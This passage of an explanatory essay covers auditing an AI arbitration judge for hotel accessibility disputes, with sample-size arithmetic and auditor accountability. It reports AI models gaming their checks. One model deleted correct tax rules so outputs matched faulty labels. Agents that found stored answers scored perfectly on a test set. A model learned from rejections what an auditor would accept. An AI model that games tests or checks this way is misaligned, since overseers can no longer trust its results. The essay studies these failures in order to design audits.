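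Stone's draft applies this idea to overrides. A new ruling points to the original record and takes precedence because it is valid and more recent, without erasing anything. Anyone with the record can work out which ruling applies, provided the timestamps are trustworthy. A ruling remains valid even if its arbitrator later loses authorisation, so a bad ruling stays in force until a party successfully appeals it.

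Permanent records can expose private evidence and preserve false accusations. Xu and colleagues tested a compromise that keeps a short numerical summary of each text's meaning for when an auditor can no longer see the original. An auditor using the summary would tell a faithful statement from one with altered content about 74% of the time. With an ordinary fingerprint of the text, the auditor would do no better than chance. The researchers don't consider this result enough to justify using the system by itself.

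Rulings can also decide later cases. Stone's draft encourages this by requiring arbitrators to look up earlier rulings on similar contracts and either follow them or explain the difference. That makes results more predictable, but it can cause later rulings to repeat a mistake. The travel website could instead let each ruling lapse after a year, or sooner if the hotel rebuilds its entrance. If a quarter of the 1,080 disputes came back each year, the judge would have 270 more to decide.

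Rulings that nobody has checked should also stay out of the data used to train the next judge. Wahi describes software that turned human reviewers' comments into labels and, because of a fault, marked some contracts as compliant when the reviewers had called them violations. Another AI model then deleted correct tax rules from a system's instructions so that the system's answers would match the labels. This case supports the limit on training data more directly than it supports expiry dates. The limit leaves much less data, which may be unrepresentative if people check only the rulings that somebody appealed. Neither safeguard can remove copies that other websites have already made.

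### How many rulings should auditors check?

Suppose 5% of the judge's 1,080 rulings are wrong, which is 54 rulings. An auditor who picks one at random has a 95% chance of getting a correct one. The chance of picking 59 and finding only correct ones is about

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

A random audit of 59 rulings therefore has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. If the auditor fails to recognise one error in five, the audit needs 74 rulings for the same chance of finding one.

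An auditor who finds one error also learns little about how many there are. To estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points, the auditor would need to check about 320 of the 1,080 rulings. At $100 per inspection, that would cost about $32,000, compared with $5,900 for checking 59. Someone other than the judge's operator should choose the sample, and only after the judge has ruled, so that the operator can't take extra care over those cases.

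The 1,800 disputes settled by fixed rules need their own sample, because code can fail too. In an early version of one of Wahi's systems, a model replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's answers became unreadable, and the software silently recorded 3 out of 5 each time. Those scores happened to be slightly closer to the reference scores than the working judge's had been, so the system selected the broken version, and a person discovered the mistake.

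The largest group is the 97,000 claims that nobody challenged. If only 1% of them are false, that is 970 false claims, about 18 times the number of wrong rulings by the judge. An audit of rulings cannot find them. Some may have gone unchallenged because the challengers' AI agents share a weakness with the website's system, and others because a guest who found a step went to another hotel instead of challenging the claim.

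If 1% of unchallenged claims are false, the auditor needs a random sample of 299 of them for a 95% chance of including a false one. This sample size depends on the error rate and hardly at all on the size of the group. A single sample of 59 from all 100,000 claims would not work, because on average it would include fewer than one of the judge's rulings.

### Who checks the auditors?

An auditor can also be wrong, and a second auditor who checks the first will need checking too. Wahi's auditor was an AI judge, with the weaknesses the paper describes. Each rejection gave the model that wrote the draft more information about what the auditor would accept. Wahi limited the model to three attempts, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

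One way to end the chain is for the website, the charity and a hotel association to each audit a sample of another's decisions, so that nobody is at the top. Stone's draft similarly recommends having an independent panel check a random sample of rulings, and watching for pairs of arbitrators who agree suspiciously often. Mutual checks take so little effort that they can run all the time, but they fail if the auditors collude or make the same mistakes.

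Planted cases can reveal some of these failures. One of Wahi's test sets contained a case whose official answer no honest analysis could produce. AI agents that found the stored answers got all 47 cases right, including that one, which showed that they had cheated. Without access to the answers, the same system scored 68.1%. But somebody has to write such cases and keep them secret, and an agent that cheated on only some cases could go undetected.

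Outside facts are a firmer basis for ending a dispute than another judge's opinion. If the inspector measures a 12-centimetre step at the entrance, it doesn't matter how many judges and auditors thought the entrance was level. The measurement can still be wrong or be entered incorrectly in the database, as happened with the contract labels, but anyone can visit the hotel and measure again. Such facts may be expensive to get or arrive too late, and for some claims, such as that a hotel is romantic, they don't exist.

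The last option is a human auditor whom others can remove from office. The auditor can be useful without being better than the AI judge at finding the truth, because people who lose confidence in the auditor can appoint someone else. An arbiter that nobody can replace fails one of the five tests of accountability. It matters who can remove the auditor. Stone's own company chooses ADRP's pool of arbitrators, and according to the draft, one operator could come to dominate it. If the travel website alone could dismiss the auditor, it might dismiss an honest one whose findings were embarrassing. If hotels and guests shared that power, they would still need published audit results to know when to use it.

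These stopping points suit different disputes. Measurement should come first wherever it is possible, and mutual checks can cover routine rulings that nobody has the money to inspect. But neither can determine whether a portable ramp should count as step-free access. Someone has to choose that rule, and the hotels and guests it affects need a way to change it or replace whoever made it.
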